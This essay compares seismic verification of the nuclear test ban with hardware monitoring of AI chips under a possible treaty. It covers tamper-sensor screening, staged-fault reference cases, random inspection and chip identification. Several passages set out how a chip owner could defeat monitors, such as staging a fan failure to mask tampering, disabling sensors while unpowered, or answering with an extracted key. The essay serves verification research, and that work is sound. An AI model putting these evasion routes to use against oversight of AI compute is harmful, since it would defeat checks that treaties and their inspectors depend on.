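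Hiding a test may be easier than this suggests. According to a summary reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, the detector in a study by Joshua Carmichael and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, finds a buried explosion of 1.7 tons 97 percent of the time, but only 37 percent of the time if an earthquake happens within 100 seconds and about 250 km of it. But a hidden explosion still produces the seismic waves of an explosion, and a tester also has to suppress every other kind of signal, as the National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) points out.

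Unlike a nuclear tester, a chip's owner can make the innocent explanation for an alert true. The owner could switch off a fan, let the chip overheat until an alert goes out, and then alter the chip during the repair. The temperature log would be genuine, and so would the fan failure. A screen that cleared every alert preceded by a fan failure would clear this one too.

Evidence of a benign cause is therefore weak evidence against interference. The screen needs a measurement that is inconsistent with interference, just as a depth of 40 km is inconsistent with a nuclear test regardless of what else happened nearby. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes a design that might supply one. The enclosure's physical structure provides the key that encrypts the information inside, so breaking the enclosure destroys the key. If the chip can still use its key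 after the alert, the enclosure is probably intact, whatever happened to the fan.

An indictment unsealed in March 2026 accuses three men of setting up thousands of non-working replicas in place of AI servers that had already been smuggled to China, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. The replicas were allegedly meant to deceive the manufacturer's auditors and later a US Department of Commerce inspection. One of the accused and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers. IAPS adds that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. These allegations are unproven and concern missing chips rather than altered ones, but they suggest how much effort an owner might put into faking evidence.

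Because owners can stage faults deliberately, the monitor also needs the screen's error rate for the worst method of tampering, not just the average. The worked example of 100,000 chips assumed that a screen wrongly clears 2 percent of tampered chips. That could be the average over ten equally common methods, if the screen always catches nine and misses the tenth 20 percent of the time. The type of an earthquake does not depend on the screening rule, but an owner who knew how the screen worked would use the tenth method every time. Showing that the error rate is below 2 percent for each of the ten methods would take 1,490 staged cases without a miss, instead of 149.

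The best response is to open a random sample of the enclosures that the screen has cleared. In the worked example, the screen clears 800 benign alerts a year. Inspecting one in 20 of the cleared alerts would add about 40 inspections to the existing 200. If the owner had staged 50 faults that all passed the screen, inspectors would have a 92 percent chance of picking at least one. With five staged faults the chance would be only 23 percent, so random inspection protects against a large campaign of staged faults but does little against a handful of altered chips.

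### Too few known cases of tampering

Seismologists have records of more than 2,000 nuclear tests and a great many earthquakes, so they know what each looks like. No international agreement on AI chips exists yet, so there are no known cases of tampering under one. This difference in evidence is smaller for the cases that matter most, because seismologists also have hardly any records of tests that someone tried to muffle. The National Research Council lists three nuclear explosions in cavities, only one of which was almost fully decoupled (muffled by the cavity).

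Engineers also have to rebuild part of the record for each new generation of chips. The rock under a test site stays the same, so seismologists could compare the earthquake of 27 February 2022 near Lop Nor with China's much earlier nuclear tests there. A new chip has different heat, power and failure patterns, and perhaps different sensors. Engineers could keep more of the record by using one enclosure design across several generations. Baker and colleagues note that some monitoring devices outside the chip could be added to existing hardware. A record of how such a device fails would remain useful when the chip changes.

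*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests giving chips a wide variety of designs, so that an attacker who defeats one design can reach only a fraction of the chips. This is a sensible precaution, but every design needs its own reference cases. With ten methods of tampering, going from one design to five raises the number of staged cases from 1,490 to 7,450. A few long-lived designs may be the best compromise.

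Whether staged tampering can fill the gap depends on how well it represents real tampering. In seismology, using conventional explosives as a substitute for nuclear ones gave misleading results at first. The American Cowboy experiments of 1959 used conventional explosives in salt cavities to measure decoupling, and early estimates put the reduction in the seismic signal at a factor of 100 to 150. OTA explains that conventional explosives are much less efficient in a large cavity than when packed tightly in rock. Correcting for this lowered the figure to about 70, close to the result of the 1966 nuclear test Sterling.

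Calculations also overstated how well a cheater could hide a test in a cavity. According to the National Research Council, a prediction made just before Sterling gave a decoupling factor of about 125, while the measured value was about 72. Researchers then adjusted their models to fit Sterling and applied them to a larger Soviet test of 1976, in a cavity too small to decouple it fully. The models gave factors of 50 to 65, while recordings at distant stations showed 12 to 15.

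Staged tampering would have one clear advantage over these experiments, because engineers can open a real enclosure and alter a real chip as often as their budget allows. Seismologists have to use chemical explosives because the test ban rules out further nuclear tests. But engineers will try the tampering methods they know, and a government with years to prepare may find others. Exercises would therefore probably overstate how well the sensors work, which is more dangerous for a monitor than understating it.

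Also, few people could play the attacker. One hardware security academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States had perhaps 100 to 200 researchers in the field, including graduate students, and only a handful of groups that were very good at attacking hardware.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests a monitor that looks for signs of undeclared training in the electric current a GPU draws. The test used 188 staged episodes of such training, some as short as 5.1 seconds. The best detector caught all of them, typically three seconds after the first training step, and raised no false alarm that day while the chip was generating text.

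If the 188 episodes were independent, we could be 95 percent confident that the monitor misses fewer than 1.6 percent of such cases. But they all came from one experiment, in which the monitor looked for a forbidden use of the chip rather than physical interference. The result is good evidence that staging cases is practical, but only weak evidence of how well a monitor would do against an opponent who had studied it.

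The shortage of cases is serious but fixable. Baker, in his 2023 comparison with nuclear arms control, recommends building an initial, incomplete verification system that states can complete later if they find the political will. Such a system would also start collecting records of faults and staged cases years before anyone had to rely on them.

### Sensors in the suspect's hands

A state that hosts an IMS station could interfere with it, but the waves from a test spread in all directions, and stations in other countries record them too. North Korea could not stop arrays in South Korea and Russia from recording its explosions.

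Unlike a seismic station, a tamper sensor has no neighbours to record what it misses. It sits in the owner's building, runs on the owner's electricity and reports through the owner's network. If someone disables it without setting it off, there may be no record of the act. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* warns that safeguards could be suspended whenever the hardware has no power, which would leave it open to tampering. Baker and colleagues expect that both on-chip and off-chip monitoring can probably be circumvented until research makes substantial progress.

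The difference that most weakens the lesson is that the list of chip alerts may be incomplete, and sorting it carefully will not reveal what is missing. Seismic screening starts from a bulletin of events that the suspect could not edit, and analysts then work out what caused each one.

When the Norwegian array ARCESS was under repair during the Kara Sea event of 1997, nobody had reason to find the missing data suspicious. But monitors should ask why every time a chip stops reporting. Baker and colleagues note that a refusal to cooperate could count as a sign of a violation, as it does in nuclear non-proliferation, or as a breach of procedure in its own right. Treating it as a breach of procedure is easier to defend, because the monitor does not have to prove why the data are missing.

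Monitors can also add evidence from outside the building. Like the depth rule, the location check based on response times relies on a physical limit, since an owner can delay a chip's answer but cannot make it travel faster than light. The check shows where a chip is, but not whether it is intact. It also depends on the chip's secret key, and an owner who had extracted the key could have another device answer in the chip's place.

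People might also reveal tampering. Physically altering chips would probably take hardware specialists and accomplices in the data centre, any of whom might talk. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but of uncertain effectiveness, because their success depends largely on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain. Whistleblowing about a secret nuclear test is uncertain for the same reason, but seismic stations at least provide an independent record.

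### Examining the chip itself

The event of 22 June 2020 near Lop Nor remained unresolved because the seismic waves had passed and left only a few weak records. A suspicious chip still exists after an alert, so inspectors can remove it, test it and compare it with others, which may resolve a case that the monitoring data cannot.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) recommends inspecting critical hardware before its first use and periodically afterwards, using X-ray or similar imaging, material analysis and electrical tests. The first inspection would be especially valuable because inspectors could compare an image from before installation with the chip after an alert, a direct comparison that seismologists rarely have.

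Ansari cites an AI assurance scheme whose highest level includes destructive testing of hardware samples. The scheme's developers call that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". Baker says the preparations for an agreement would need to include private, secure and affordable methods of checking hardware, since a chip may hold its owner's secrets.

Inspectors must also know that they have the right chip. Otherwise, an owner could hand over an intact chip and keep the altered one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (June 2025) says that basic serial numbers would not withstand an adversary. It suggested a unique identifier based on a secret key or on tiny physical differences between chips, and estimated that this was one to three years away.

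Inspectors could have routine access to chips, whereas an inspection under the test-ban treaty would need 30 votes in the Executive Council. In the regime that *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes as technically sufficient, every chip sits in a monitored facility, inspectors initially have continuous physical access, and any hardware they cannot verify stays switched off. For exported chips, IAPS suggests the cheaper measure of asking the buyer at short notice to send some back, which it rates as highly effective but untried.

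The ability to examine a chip outweighs the shortage of reference cases, provided that inspectors actually get the chip. Each examination also adds a case of known cause to the record. Seismologists could collect such cases only when an earthquake was large enough to identify or someone announced an explosion.

### One test against thousands of chips

The test-ban treaty treats a single explosion of any size as a breach, whereas a rule on AI chips would probably have a threshold. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. A much lower limit would affect ordinary consumers, because 100 high-end gaming GPUs have the computing power of 33 H100s. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) suggests that states go lower and require reports of all clusters larger than 16 H100s. Under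 either approach, one altered chip adds very little computing power, but thousands of them could support a secret training run.

Someone who needs many altered chips has to escape detection many times. *Seismological evasion*, an older study of hiding a test behind an earthquake, defines success for the evader as a chance below 10 percent that three or more stations detect the explosion, and success for the monitor as a 90 percent chance. The table shows how the chance of being detected at least once grows with the number of attempts, even when the chance per attempt is small.

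| Attempts | 10% chance each, independent | 2% chance each, independent | 10% chance, all caught or all missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 2% | 10% |
| 6 (as many as North Korea's tests) | 47% | 11% | 10% |
| 22 | 90% | 36% | 10% |
| 100 | more than 99.9% | 87% | 10% |

An evader who meets the study's standard on one attempt would fall far short of it over 22 attempts. A nuclear tester may need only a few explosions, while a chip owner would need to succeed hundreds or thousands of times. OTA noted that even a slight chance of detection may deter cheating, although a government that wants confidence in a treaty will demand a much higher chance.

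The important exception is the last column, which applies when one method defeats the sensors every time. That possibility is a reason to use different kinds of sensor and to open some enclosures at random.

The IDC's screening is cautious because missing a single test could be so serious. That reason is much weaker for a single chip. Suppose the monitor in the worked example loosened its screen, so that it cleared 95 percent of benign alerts instead of 80 percent, but wrongly cleared 20 percent of tampered chips instead of 2 percent. Harmless faults would then lead to 50 inspections a year instead of 200. If 50 tampered chips raised alerts, 40 of them would still reach an inspector. Missing one violation in five would be unacceptable under a treaty that forbids even one test, but it could be a good trade-off for a rule covering thousands of chips, as long as the misses were independent.

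The monitor should keep the IDC's caution for groups of alerts. Several uncleared alerts at one site, or several with the same unusual feature, should lead to an inspection even if each one alone would not. The monitor for supply current uses a simple version of this idea, starting an alarm only after it flags three of five consecutive short stretches of the record. One false-flag rate in that study was 0.6 percent per stretch. At that rate, if the errors were independent, any given five stretches would contain three or more false flags about twice in a million. Neighbouring stretches probably share errors, so the real rate would be higher.

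A single altered chip can reveal a weakness in its whole design. If inspectors find that someone got into an enclosure without setting off its sensors, the same method may work on every chip of that design, including those that never raised an alert. They should treat such a chip as they would a whole group of alerts. This is a reason to examine some single alerts thoroughly, even when the monitor could leave most of them uninvestigated.

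The right balance may also shift over time. *How to Catch a GPU* warns that some policies become harder to enforce as the facility needed for a given AI capability shrinks. It notes that this alone does not weaken the monitoring of individual chips. But if a dangerous system eventually needed hundreds of chips instead of thousands, a screen that missed one tampered chip in five would become harder to justify, and the monitor would have to move back towards the IDC's stricter rule.
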